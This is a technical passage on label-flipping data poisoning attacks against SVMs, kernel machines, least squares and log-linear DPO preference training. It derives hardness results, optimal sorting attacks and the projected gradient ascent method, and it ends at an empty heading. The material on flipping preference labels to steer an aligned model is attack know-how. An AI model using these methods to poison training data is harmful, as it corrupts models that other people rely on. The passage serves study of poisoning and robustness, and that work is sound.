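Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. If the numbers in a partition problem are small whole numbers, a program can solve it quickly by listing every sum that can be made from the first number, then from the first two, and so on. With many features, however, the problem can be hard even when the numbers are small. Suppose each feature records whether an email contains a given word, all the emails have the same label, and the prescribed sum has a 1 for every word. The attacker must then find a set of emails such that each word appears in exactly one of them. This is the exact cover problem, which is NP-hard even though every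 entry is 0 or 1.

Xiao and colleagues say their version is an "NP-hard subset selection problem" but give no proof or reference. They add that it includes SVM training as a subproblem, but that is not evidence of hardness, because SVM training is convex and solvers handle it quickly. The derivation above does not cover their version, because their objective is a loss instead of a cosine. A proof for an SVM without a bias appears below.

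### The same problem in preference data

Log-linear DPO, whose objective is a regularised logistic loss, leads to the same selection problem. Yang and colleagues proved that flipping one comparison shifts the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the parameters. In the notation used here the vector is $y_i x_i$, so their theorem is the derivative of the logistic identity above. They state that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether some set of flips can bring the gradient at a target model to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of zero. With $\varepsilon=0$ and one feature, this is the subset-sum problem again.

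Most attackers only need the flips to leave a small gradient at the target. If its length is at most $\varepsilon$ and the objective is strongly convex with constant $\mu$, the trained parameters lie within $\varepsilon/\mu$ of the target. If no feature vector is longer than 1, one flip moves the gradient by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is DPO's temperature constant. Yang and colleagues use this to show that an exact attack needs at least $\|g\|/(2\beta)$ flips, where $g$ is the clean gradient at the target.

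They propose two approximate solvers. The lattice method searches all whole-number combinations of the shift vectors and penalises large coefficients, because an attacker can flip each label only once. The greedy method repeatedly picks the comparison whose shift is most closely aligned with what remains of the required sum, and subtracts that shift. It ignores the sign of the alignment, so it can pick a shift that points the wrong way and increases the remainder.

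To test the solvers, Yang and colleagues chose a hidden set of flips and used the sum of their shift vectors as the target, so an exact solution was guaranteed to exist. With 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and seven hidden flips, both methods found the right set. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method 0.00014 seconds. With 401 comparisons chosen at random and ten hidden flips, the greedy method made more mistakes because many of the shift vectors pointed in similar directions.

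These tests probably avoid the hard case. The subset-sum problem becomes difficult only when the vectors are linearly dependent, as they must be when there are more comparisons than features. The comparisons had 768 features each, and 50 or even 401 vectors in 768 dimensions are normally linearly independent. Only one combination of independent vectors gives the required sum, and solving linear equations finds it. The synthetic tests did not have more comparisons than features either.

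Kusaka and colleagues study preference data with many more comparisons than features, and let the attacker change the probability of each verdict instead of flipping it outright. The condition on the sum stays the same, but each $z_i$ can now be any number from 0 to 1. Finding the smallest total change that forces a given model is then a linear program, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, and standard solvers can handle large linear programs. So hitting an exact target is hard only because flips must be whole. In practice, if $m$ people judge each comparison, the attacker can change the probabilities only in steps of $1/m$.

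The linear program can also make an existing attack work with fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues start from the attack's flips and look for a smaller set of changes with the same sum, which leads to the same trained model. They report the largest reductions when there are few features relative to the amount of data, which makes sense because the sum then imposes few constraints on many labels.

Rounding the linear program's answer gives a real attack that comes close to the target. The following derivation is for logistic regression with the regulariser $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$. The program has $k$ equations, one per feature, and if it has a solution, it has an optimal one with at most $k$ fractional entries. Rounding each to the nearer of 0 and 1 adds at most $k/2$ flips and changes the sum by at most $kR/2$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input, so the retrained model lies within $CkR/2$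 of the target. With 5,000 labels and 20 features, at most 20 labels need rounding. The bound is weak when $C$ is large, although the loss usually adds curvature that makes the real error smaller. It also assumes a budget large enough to reach the target, so it does not help an attacker seeking the best model within a smaller budget.

### Strongly regularised SVMs

With a very small $C$, the SVM's response to new labels has a simple formula. Let $K_{ij}$ be the kernel value for training points $i$ and $j$, which for a linear classifier is $x_i\cdot x_j$. The trained weights are $w=\sum_i \alpha_i y'_i x_i$, and the solver finds the dual coefficients $\alpha$ by minimising

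$$D(\alpha)=-\sum_i\alpha_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,y'_i y'_j K_{ij}\qquad\text{with } 0\le\alpha_i\le C .$$

Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that all the coefficients equal $C$, whatever the labels are, if

$$\sum_{j}|K_{ij}|\le \frac1C\quad\text{for every } i .$$

The proof looks at the slope of $D$ in each direction:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\alpha_i}=\sum_j y'_i y'_j\alpha_j K_{ij}-1\;\le\; C\sum_j|K_{ij}|-1\;\le\;0 .$$

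The slope is never positive in the allowed region, so raising a coefficient never increases $D$. Therefore $D$ is at its minimum when every $\alpha_i$ equals its upper limit, $C$.

The same condition simplifies the hinge loss. It keeps $|w\cdot x_i|$ at or below 1 for every training point and every labelling, so flipping the label of a point with margin $m$ changes the loss by exactly $2m$. The trained model is $w=C\sum_i y'_i x_i$, which is $C$ times the difference between the sums of the inputs in the two classes.

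The theorem does not apply to an SVM with an unpenalised bias. Such a bias adds the constraint $\sum_i\alpha_i y'_i=0$, which equal coefficients satisfy only if the two classes have the same size. If they do, a single flip makes their sizes unequal. A penalised bias causes no difficulty, because it only adds 1 to every $K_{ij}$.

Now suppose that the attacker wants to change the prediction for one test point $t$, which is positive on the clean data. Its score is $C\sum_i y'_i K_{ti}$, so training point $i$ contributes $a_i=y_iK_{ti}$, leaving out the factor $C$. A flip turns $a_i$ into $-a_i$. After flipping the labels in a set $F$, the score is proportional to

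$$\sum_{i=1}^n a_i-2\sum_{i\in F}a_i .$$

The best attack is to sort the contributions and flip the largest first, because no other set of the same size can subtract more. For example, if the contributions are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2, the score is their sum, 1.6, and the flipped contributions must add up to more than 0.8. The largest is only 0.5, so the attacker needs two flips. Flipping 0.5 and 0.4 brings the score down to −0.2. The sort takes time proportional to $n\log n$, and the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model.

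Sorting is no longer optimal if flips have different costs. Suppose one flip contributes 7 and costs 6, while two others each contribute 5 and cost 5. With a budget of 10, the first flip has the highest contribution, both in total and per unit of cost, but choosing it leaves too little budget for another. The other two together contribute 10. With different costs, even the attack on a single test point becomes a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, although it too is easy when the costs are small whole numbers.

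An attacker who wants two predictions at once may also face a hard problem. The following derivation shows this for an SVM with small $C$ and no bias. Take an even number $n$ of training points $(a_i, M-a_i)$, all labelled +1, where $M$ is at least as large as every $a_i$. The attacker may flip up to half of the labels and wants neither $(1,0)$ nor $(0,1)$ to have a positive score. If the attacker flips $q$ labels, the two scores add up to $CM(n-2q)$, which cannot be negative within the budget, so both scores must be zero. The attacker must therefore flip exactly half the points, and the $a_i$ of those points must add up to half the total. Finding such points is the partition problem with two groups of equal size, which is still NP-hard.

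Mohgaonkar and colleagues find a similar contrast with more than two classes, where the class with the highest score wins. They state that finding the fewest flips that produce one particular class is NP-hard, because that class has to beat all the others at once. Finding the fewest flips that produce any wrong class is easy. For each alternative class, they count the flips it needs to overtake the original winner, and they take the smallest count. They can ignore the other classes in each count because the prediction still changes if a third class wins after those flips.

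A small $C$ may reduce the victim's accuracy. With 5,000 training points and kernel values that average 0.5 in absolute value, $C$ can be at most 0.0004. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive in this range. It did not vary with $C$ there, because changing $C$ only rescales the scores. For their features from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the condition held for $C$ up to around 100, so it hardly restricted the choice of $C$.

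### Least squares and kernel regression

A learner with squared loss is easy to attack at a single test point for any value of $C$. Kernel regression, which minimises the squared loss plus the usual regulariser, predicts

$$f(t)=\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\,y'_i,\qquad q=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t,$$

where $k_t$ lists the kernel values between the test point and the training points, and $\lambda=1/(2C)$. The numbers $q_i$ depend on the inputs but not on the labels. Suppose again that the clean prediction is positive. Then $y_iq_i$ takes the place of $y_iK_{ti}$, and flipping the largest values first is optimal for the same reason as before. The attacker does have to solve a linear system involving the whole $n\times n$ kernel matrix. The small-$C$ SVM avoids this, and for that reason Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran kernel regression on a full training set only for the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

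Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) used the same linearity earlier for ordinary linear regression in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*. They were more interested in unreliable data than in attackers. In one example, a company suspects that its records understate women's salaries by up to \$10,000 each, and wants to know how much this could change the salary a model proposes for a new employee. Their algorithm calculates how much each permitted change would move the prediction and applies the changes with the largest effect. They also considered a mixed-integer linear program but found it far too slow.

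Meyer and colleagues' method can restrict the changes to part of the dataset, which suits the crowd worker described earlier. She sorts the contributions of only the items assigned to her, so the restriction makes her problem smaller and no harder.

Sorting flips by their effect is optimal only for the linear quantity itself. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies a classifier that takes a weighted vote among many linear classifiers, each trained on a randomly altered copy of the labels. Sorting finds the flips that most reduce the probability of a correct vote, but the classifier decides using a bound on that probability, and the same flips may not be the best against the bound.

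### Goals that are convex in the weights

The previous section showed that the weights of a least-squares classifier are affine in $z$, so the clean squared loss reaches its relaxed maximum at a set of whole flips. The same reasoning applies to any attacker's objective that is convex in $w$, and to SVMs that satisfy the small-$C$ condition. These cases fall between those that a sort can solve and those that need a fully general search. The rest of this subsection is a derivation.

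In all these cases the maximum lies at a corner of the relaxed set

$$\{z:\;0\le z_i\le1,\;\textstyle\sum_i z_i\le B\}$$

meaning a point of the set that does not lie midway between two other points of the set.

If $B$ is a whole number, every corner consists of whole flips. If a point $z$ of the set has a fractional entry and its entries add up to less than $B$, that entry can increase or decrease slightly without leaving the set, so $z$ lies midway between two other points and is not a corner. If the entries add up to exactly $B$, at least one other entry must also be fractional. Moving a small amount from one of these entries to the other, or back, leaves the total unchanged, so again $z$ is not a corner. With a budget of 2.5, however, two whole flips and a half flip form a corner.

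The relaxed problem therefore has the same maximum as the original one for these objectives. The table compares the main objectives when $w$ is affine in $z$ and $B$ is a whole number.

| Attacker's objective | Shape in $w$ | Can partial flips beat whole ones? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of one test point | Linear | No | A sort solves it |
| Loss on clean data | Convex | No | The relaxation can have many local maxima |
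| Closeness to a target, $-\tfrac12\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ | Concave | Yes | The relaxation is easy, but its solution may need rounding |
| Cosine with a target | Neither | Yes | NP-hard with whole flips |

Maximising a convex function can still be hard. For example, maximising the objective of Xiao and colleagues, the clean hinge loss plus $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, is NP-hard for an SVM without a bias. The proof uses the small-$C$ theorem.

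The construction starts with a network of nodes joined by links, each given an arbitrary direction. Each node becomes an input with one feature per link, which is 1 if the link starts at the node, −1 if it ends there, and 0 otherwise. Every input appears in the training set twice, with labels +1 and −1, and the attacker is allowed one flip per node. If $C$ is small enough, all the clean margins are at most 1, so the clean hinge loss is $C\sum_i(1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i)$. The $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ terms for the two copies of each input cancel, so this loss is constant. The attacker can raise only the remaining term, $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$.

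Flipping one label in each pair gives both copies of a node the same label, and by convexity some attack of this form is optimal. The weight for a link is then $\pm4C$ if its two ends have different labels and zero if they have the same label. So $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ equals $8C^2$ times the number of links between the positive and negative nodes. Maximising it means dividing the network into two groups with as many links between them as possible. This is max-cut, another standard NP-hard problem.

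The problem in this construction is hard only because the objective includes the regulariser $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$. Without that term, the objective is the clean hinge loss, which for a small-$C$ SVM is linear in the flips, so sorting finds the best attack.

The cosine is not convex in $w$, so the argument about corners does not apply to it. Take two training points, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both labelled +1, with squared loss, a target of $(0,1)$ and a budget of one flip. The clean model points along $(1,1)$ and has a cosine of 0.71 with the target. Flipping the first label makes the model point along $(-1,1)$, which has the same cosine. The relaxed problem also allows half a flip, which sets the first weight to zero and gives a cosine of 1. A solver would return this as a perfect attack, although no real attack within the budget does better than leaving the labels unchanged.

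## Kernel machines and the representer theorem

An attacker can compare the victim's weights with a target $w^*$ coordinate by coordinate only if the attacker can list the weights, which may be impossible for a kernel machine. A kernel machine applies a fixed transformation $\phi$, called a feature map, to every input and trains a linear classifier on the results, so that $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. The boundary, which is flat in the transformed space, can be curved in the original input space. Some feature maps produce vectors with infinitely many entries, so $w$ does too.

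### Kernels and feature maps

Take inputs with two features, and let $K(x,x')=(x\cdot x')^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$(x_1x_1'+x_2x_2')^2 = x_1^2x_1'^2+2x_1x_2x_1'x_2'+x_2^2x_2'^2 ,$$

which is the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ for the feature map

$$\phi(x)=(x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2).$$

For $x=(1,2)$ and $x'=(3,1)$, the inner product of the inputs is 5, so $K=5^2=25$. Computing the inner product of $\phi(x)=(1,2\sqrt2,4)$ and $\phi(x')=(9,3\sqrt2,1)$ is longer but gives the same value, $9+12+4=25$.

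This $K$ is a polynomial kernel of degree 2. In general, a kernel is any function that returns $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ for some feature map $\phi$. The extra features let a linear classifier solve problems it otherwise could not. For example, no straight line separates $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ from $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, but a linear classifier with weights $(0,1,0)$ on the transformed inputs does.

Computing the kernel takes much less work than computing the feature map when there are many features. W8a, one of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues use, has 300 features. The kernel $(1+x\cdot x')^2$ corresponds to 45,451 transformed features and $(1+x\cdot x')^3$ to about 4.6 million, yet computing either kernel takes only about 300 multiplications.

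The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

$$K(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. For inputs with a single feature, expanding $e^{2\gamma xx'}$ as a power series shows that the transformed features are

$$e^{-\gamma x^2}\sqrt{\frac{(2\gamma)^j}{j!}}\;x^j\qquad\text{for } j=0,1,2,\dots$$

The list never ends, although $K$ itself takes one line to compute.

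A symmetric function $K$ is a kernel exactly when $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jK(x_i,x_j)$ is nonnegative for any inputs $x_i$ and any numbers $c_i$. The condition is necessary because, if $K$ comes from a feature map $\phi$, the sum is the squared length of $\sum_i c_i\phi(x_i)$. *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola, 2001) explains why it is also sufficient. The paper represents each input $x$ by the function $K(\cdot,x)$, which gives the similarity of $x$ to every possible input, and defines an inner product between such functions that returns the kernel. Kernels can also compare inputs that are not lists of numbers, such as strings of text.

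### Why $n$ numbers are enough

Suppose that the learner minimises the sum of two terms. One is a loss that depends on $w$ only through the scores $w\cdot\phi(x_1),\dots,w\cdot\phi(x_n)$, and the other is a penalty that strictly increases with $\|w\|$. The representer theorem states that every minimiser then has the form

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\phi(x_i).$$

So $n$ numbers describe the trained model completely, even if $w$ has infinitely many entries.

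The proof splits $w$ into two parts. Let $u$ be the combination of the vectors $\phi(x_i)$ that lies closest to $w$, and let $v=w-u$ be the remainder, which is at right angles to every $\phi(x_i)$. This split is ordinary geometry in a finite-dimensional space, and the projection theorem, which *RKHS Notes* (2026) proves, guarantees it in the infinite-dimensional spaces that kernels need.

The remainder has no effect on the scores, because

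$$w\cdot\phi(x_i)=u\cdot\phi(x_i)+v\cdot\phi(x_i)=u\cdot\phi(x_i).$$

The loss is therefore the same for $w$ and $u$. By Pythagoras' theorem, $\|w\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$, so the penalty is lower for $u$ unless $v$ is zero. A minimiser must have $v=0$, so it is a linear combination of the $\phi(x_i)$.

For example, when a linear classifier is trained on the single point $(1,0)$, the second weight has no effect on that point's score but adds to the penalty, so training sets it to zero.

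Schölkopf and colleagues credit the theorem for squared loss to a 1971 paper by George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba, while Zhao and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by the same pair. The two were studying smoothing splines, smooth curves fitted to noisy data. Wahba (2013), in *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment*, recalls that one of them, probably Kimeldorf, thought the result too trivial to submit. Its connection with classifiers became clear much later. At a conference in 1996, Vladimir Vapnik described the SVM just after Wahba had spoken, and an audience member remarked that the SVM looked like Wahba's work. The theorem covers both the hinge and logistic losses, since each depends only on the scores.

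The theorem holds for non-convex losses, but its proof needs a penalty based on the Euclidean length of $w$. The proof fails for a learner that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, because Pythagoras' theorem does not apply to that sum. For a learner with an unpenalised bias, Schölkopf and colleagues state a version of the theorem in which the trained function is a combination of kernel values plus a constant, so the attacker has $n+1$ numbers to find.

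### Finding the coefficients

Zhao and colleagues write the coefficients as $c_i=\alpha_iy'_i$, where $y'_i$ is the contaminated label:

$$w=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,y'_i\,\phi(x_i).$$

For a smooth loss, setting the gradient of the training objective to zero shows what the $\alpha_i$ are. Let $m_i=y'_i\,w\cdot\phi(x_i)$ be the margin on the contaminated label, and write the loss as a function $L(m)$. Then

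$$w+C\sum_{i=1}^n L'(m_i)\,y'_i\,\phi(x_i)=0,\qquad\text{so we can take}\quad \alpha_i=-C\,L'(m_i).$$

The coefficient measures how strongly the loss at point $i$ affects the model. The hinge loss has a kink at $m_i=1$, where the coefficient can take any value from 0 to $C$.

To find the $\alpha_i$ without computing $w$, a solver can use the dual problem, which has one variable per training point. Let $Q_{ij}=y'_iy'_jK(x_i,x_j)$. The three learners have the following training problems:

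| Learner | Problem to solve for $\alpha$ | Coefficient at the solution |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | Minimise $\tfrac12\alpha^\top Q\alpha-\sum_i\alpha_i$ with $0\le\alpha_i\le C$ | $C$ if $m_i<1$, and 0 if $m_i>1$ |
| Logistic regression | Minimise $\tfrac12\alpha^\top Q\alpha+\sum_i\left[\alpha_i\log\alpha_i+(C-\alpha_i)\log(C-\alpha_i)\right]$ with $0\le\alpha_i\le C$ | $C/(1+e^{m_i})$ |
| Least-squares SVM | Solve $\left(Q+\tfrac{1}{2C}I\right)\alpha=\mathbf 1$ | $2C(1-m_i)$ |

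Here $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. With $C=1$, a point with margin 2 has a coefficient of 0 in the SVM, 0.12 in logistic regression and −2 in the least-squares SVM. The last is negative because squared loss penalises a margin above 1 and pulls it back towards 1. Suykens, Lukas and Vandewalle point out in *Sparse Least Squares Support Vector Machine Classifiers* that the least-squares version also loses the SVM's sparseness. Many SVM coefficients are exactly zero, whereas each least-squares coefficient is proportional to the error at its point.

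Two of these problems differ from those in Zhao and colleagues' paper. One is the logistic dual, which they write as a maximisation, almost certainly because of a misprint. Yu, Huang and Lin, in *Dual Coordinate Descent Methods for Logistic Regression and Maximum Entropy Models*, give the same expression as a minimisation and prove that it has a unique solution, with every $\alpha_i$ strictly between 0 and $C$. Setting the expression's derivative to zero gives $m_i=\log\left((C-\alpha_i)/\alpha_i\right)$, which agrees with the table.

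For least squares, Zhao and colleagues give $(Q+C^{-1}I)\alpha=\mathbf 1$, with $1/C$ where the table has $1/(2C)$. Since the margins $m_i$ are the entries of $Q\alpha$, the condition $\alpha_i=2C(1-m_i)$ becomes $\alpha_i/(2C)+(Q\alpha)_i=1$, as in the table. Zhao's system is correct for a squared loss weighted by $C/2$. Suykens and colleagues use this weight, written $\gamma/2$, and obtain the matching term $\gamma^{-1}I$. In the earlier example with one training point and squared loss, the clean model has $w=2/3$, but Zhao's system gives $w=1/2$.

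The factor of two only rescales $C$, so it does not invalidate the method, but it could affect comparisons between learners. In one illustration, Zhao and colleagues set $C=1$ for all five models. If they solved the printed system, their least-squares model gave the loss half the intended weight.

In all three problems, the inputs appear only through kernel values. A label flip leaves the kernel values unchanged and reverses the signs of one row and one column of $Q$, except for the diagonal entry. The attacker can therefore compute the kernel matrix once and reuse it for every set of flips. Attacks that alter the inputs lack this advantage because they change the kernel values. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) studies such attacks. The formulas hold for any kernel, including the neural tangent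 kernel, which describes how very wide neural networks train.

### Writing out the features

The attacker still has to compute the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. With a polynomial kernel, Zhao and colleagues train the target on the explicit feature map $\phi(x)$ instead of $x$, so $w$ and $w^*$ are finite vectors. This is exact, but a high-degree kernel on many features makes the vectors very long.

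For the RBF kernel they use random Fourier features, a technique from Rahimi and Recht that replaces the infinite feature map with a finite approximation. The attacker draws $q$ random vectors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_q$ and transforms each input into $2q$ features:

$$\phi(x)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt q}\left(\sin\omega_1\!\cdot x,\ \cos\omega_1\!\cdot x,\ \dots,\ \sin\omega_q\!\cdot x,\ \cos\omega_q\!\cdot x\right).$$

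For the RBF kernel, each entry of each $\omega_j$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2\gamma$. Since $\sin a\sin b+\cos a\cos b=\cos(a-b)$, the approximate kernel is

$$\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q\cos\left(\omega_j\cdot(x-x')\right).$$

Each cosine has an expected value of exactly $K(x,x')$, so their average approaches the kernel as $q$ grows.

Zhao and colleagues leave out the factor $1/\sqrt q$, which makes the inner product about $q$ times too large. Multiplying a kernel by $q$ has the same effect on training as multiplying $C$ by $q$, apart from the treatment of the bias. So with 500 random vectors, a learner with $C=1$ would behave like one with $C=500$. Zhao and colleagues refer readers to the original paper for the detailed procedure, so their code may well have included the factor.

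The size of the error follows from the variance of the cosines. For the RBF kernel, one cosine has variance $\tfrac12(1-K^2)^2$, where $K$ is the true kernel value, so the average of $q$ of them has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1-K^2}{\sqrt{2q}} .$$

The approximation is most accurate for points that are close together, where $K$ is near 1. For distant points the typical error is about 0.03 with 500 random vectors, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 5,000.

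If an attacker wants every kernel value to be accurate at once, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded random numbers, gives a sufficient number of random vectors. With 5,000 training points, about 4,300 vectors are enough to keep all the errors below 0.1 with 99% probability. The errors can still add up in the cosine, because $\|w\|^2$ is a sum over all pairs of points. If each kernel value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the error in $\|w\|^2$ can be as large as $\varepsilon\left(\sum_i|\alpha_i|\right)^2$ for fixed coefficients. Training on the approximate kernel also changes the coefficients.

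### Using the kernel matrix alone

The attacker can avoid the approximation whenever the target is itself a combination of transformed points. Suppose that $w^*=\sum_j\beta_j\phi(s_j)$ for some inputs $s_j$. Then

$$w\cdot w^*=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\alpha_i\,y'_i\,\beta_j\,K(x_i,s_j),$$

and the two lengths are sums of the same kind. Every term is a kernel value multiplied by known coefficients.

For an availability attack the target is $-w_0$, where $w_0$ is the clean model, so the $s_j$ are the training points themselves. Let $a$ be the vector with entries $\alpha_iy'_i$ and $a^0$ the corresponding vector for the clean model. The attacker's objective becomes

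$$-\frac{a^\top K a^0}{\sqrt{a^\top K a}\,\sqrt{(a^0)^\top K a^0}} .$$

Xiao and colleagues use this formula, without the minus sign, in their alfa-tilt attack, which tries many sets of label flips and keeps the one that rotates the SVM's hyperplane furthest. They write the problem as maximising the cosine between the clean and contaminated models, but flipping no labels would do that, so they must mean maximising the angle.

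Their formula leaves out the bias. If the learner penalises the bias along with the other weights, adding 1 to every kernel value includes it in the cosine.

Here is a small example with the kernel $(x\cdot x')^2$, an SVM without a bias and $C=1$. The training points are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, both labelled +1, and the kernel matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training on the clean labels gives $\alpha=(1,0)$, so $a^0=(1,0)$. After the attacker flips the second label, training gives $\alpha=(1,\tfrac12)$, so $a=(1,-\tfrac12)$. We can calculate from $K$, without using the three transformed features, that both models have length 1 and that $a^\top Ka^0=\tfrac12$. The single flip has therefore rotated the model by 60 degrees, raising its cosine with the target from −1 to −0.5.

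Integrity attacks work in the same way. The attacker trains $w^*$ on chosen inputs, and if the training uses the victim's kernel, the representer theorem makes $w^*$ a combination of the transformed inputs. Zhao and colleagues obtained all their targets by training, except for an arbitrary one in an illustration, so they did not need random Fourier features to evaluate the cosine. The features can still save memory. With 50,000 training points, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, while 1,000 random features per point take up 0.4 gigabytes.

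The theorem also limits how closely an integrity attack can match its target. Whatever labels the attacker chooses, $w$ stays in the span of the transformed training points. If $u^*$ is the orthogonal projection of $w^*$ onto that span, then $w\cdot w^* = w\cdot u^*$, so the cosine between $w$ and $w^*$ cannot exceed $\|u^*\|/\|w^*\|$, even with an unlimited budget. With the RBF kernel, one training point $x$ and a target trained on one input $s$, this limit is $K(x,s)$. If $\gamma=0.1$ and the two inputs are 5 units apart, the limit is 0.08. The attack can still succeed when the limit is low, because a target built from a single input only requires a positive cosine.

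The angle is less clearly a sensible objective for a kernel machine. Xiao and colleagues justify it by assuming that the data are uniformly distributed in feature space, but the RBF kernel violates this assumption. Every transformed input has length 1, because $K(x,x)=1$, and any two form an angle of less than 90 degrees, because $K$ is always positive. The data therefore occupy only part of the unit sphere, and the angle objective is again only a loose guide to accuracy.

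### The coefficients still depend on every label

The representer theorem gives the form of $w$ but not the values of $\alpha$, which can change when a label is flipped. In the example with two training points, the second point's coefficient is 0 before the flip and $\tfrac12$ afterwards. An attacker who kept the old coefficients would multiply the new label by zero and wrongly conclude that the flip had no effect.

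A flip also changes the coefficients of points whose labels stay the same. The flip moves $w$, which changes other points' margins, and each coefficient depends on its point's margin. For the SVM and logistic regression, the attacker generally has to solve the dual problem again for each new set of labels.

Least squares is easier because, as in kernel regression, the products $a_i=\alpha_iy'_i$ are linear in the labels, with $a=\left(K+\tfrac{1}{2C}I\right)^{-1}y'$. One matrix inversion is therefore enough for every possible attack, although each $\alpha_i$ still generally depends on all the labels.

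The dependence of $\alpha$ on the labels matters most when an attacker wants to know how a small change in the labels would change the model. Xiao and colleagues treat $\alpha$ and the bias as functions of the labels and derive how they change with them, whereas Zhao and colleagues differentiate $w=\sum_i\alpha_iy'_i\phi(x_i)$ as if $\alpha$ were constant.

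## Projected gradient ascent step by step

Zhao and colleagues use this approximate derivative in a method they call projected gradient ascent (PGA). Gradient ascent changes variables in small steps, in the direction that increases the objective fastest, and projection moves them back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Labels cannot change by small amounts, so PGA keeps a fractional version of the attack alongside the actual one.

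Two of the attacks that PGA is modelled on largely avoid this difficulty. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) attack recommender systems by adding fake users. Their algorithm starts from random ratings, retrains the recommender, follows the gradient and clips the ratings to the permitted range. Each fake user may rate only a limited number of items, and choosing them is a discrete problem much like choosing which labels to flip. Li and colleagues pick the items at random and optimise only the ratings. Mei and Zhu also take projected gradient steps, but they require the attacker's changes to be continuous and leave changes to class labels for future work. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker's only choice is discrete.

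### The loop

The attacker supplies the training data, the target $w^*$, the budget $B$, a step size $\eta$ and a limit on the number of iterations. PGA then runs as follows:

1. Choose each entry of $z$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Round $z$ to a set of whole flips, which gives the labels $y'$.
3. Train the victim's learner on $y'$, which gives $\alpha$ and $w$.
4. Compute the gradient of the cosine at this $w$ and add $\eta$ times the gradient to the fractional $z$.
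5. Project the result onto the set where every $z_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and the entries add up to at most $B$.
6. Return to step 2, unless the method has converged or reached its limit. Before stopping, round and retrain once more, and output the rounded labels.

Step 3 always uses whole labels, so every $w$ in the run is a model that a real attack would produce. The alfa-cr attack of Xiao and colleagues instead trains on fractional labels and rounds only at intervals. The attack in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which adds and removes links in a network under the same kind of budget, rounds only once, at the end. It treats each fractional entry as a probability, draws several random sets of changes and keeps the best one within the budget.

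Because PGA rounds frequently, it never evaluates half a flip. It therefore avoids the problem in the earlier example, where half a flip gave a perfect cosine and no real attack did. However, the gradient in step 3 describes the model trained on the rounded labels, while step 4 changes the fractional $z$, so the cosine can fall when the next rounding changes the labels. PGA also outputs its latest labels, which may be worse than some it tried earlier. Keeping the best set found so far would add almost no overhead.

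### The direction of the step

Write $U$ for the cosine between $w$ and $w^*$. The chain rule splits its gradient into three factors:

$$\nabla_z U=\nabla_w U\cdot\nabla_{y'}w\cdot\nabla_z y' .$$

From left to right, these describe how the cosine changes with the weights, how the weights change with the labels, and how the labels change with $z$.

The last factor is simple. Since $y'_i=y_i(1-2z_i)$,

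$$\frac{\partial y'_i}{\partial z_i}=-2y_i ,$$

and $y'_i$ does not depend on any other entry of $z$. The factor of 2 appears because a full flip moves a label from 1 to −1 or back.

For the first factor, Zhao and colleagues differentiate the cosine:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial w_j}=\frac{\|w\|^2\,w^*_j-(w\cdot w^*)\,w_j}{\|w\|^3\,\|w^*\|} .$$

The formula is easier to read as a vector:

$$\nabla_w U=\frac{1}{\|w\|}\left(\frac{w^*}{\|w^*\|}-U\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right).$$

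The bracket is the part of the target's direction that is perpendicular to $w$. The part along $w$ would only change the length of $w$, which doesn't affect the cosine. The length of the bracket is the sine of the angle between the two vectors, so the gradient vanishes both when $w$ points towards the target and when it points in the opposite direction.

For the middle factor Zhao and colleagues use $\alpha_i x_i$ as the derivative of $w$ with respect to $y'_i$, which is an approximation because it ignores changes in $\alpha$. Multiplying the three factors gives

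$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial z_i}\approx-2\,y_i\,\alpha_i\;x_i\cdot\nabla_w U .$$

Substituting the vector formula leaves only scores. With $f(x_i)=w\cdot x_i$ and $f^*(x_i)=w^*\cdot x_i$, the entry becomes

$$-\frac{2\,y_i\,\alpha_i}{\|w\|}\left(\frac{f^*(x_i)}{\|w^*\|}-U\,\frac{f(x_i)}{\|w\|}\right).$$

When $U=0$, the second term disappears, and the step raises $z_i$ for points with positive $\alpha_i$ whose original label disagrees with the target model. The size of the increase depends on $\alpha_i$ and on how far the point lies on the wrong side of the target's boundary. The same formula works for kernel machines, with $\phi(x_i)$ in place of $x_i$. If the target is a combination of transformed points, kernel values are enough to compute every term.

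### Rounding to whole flips

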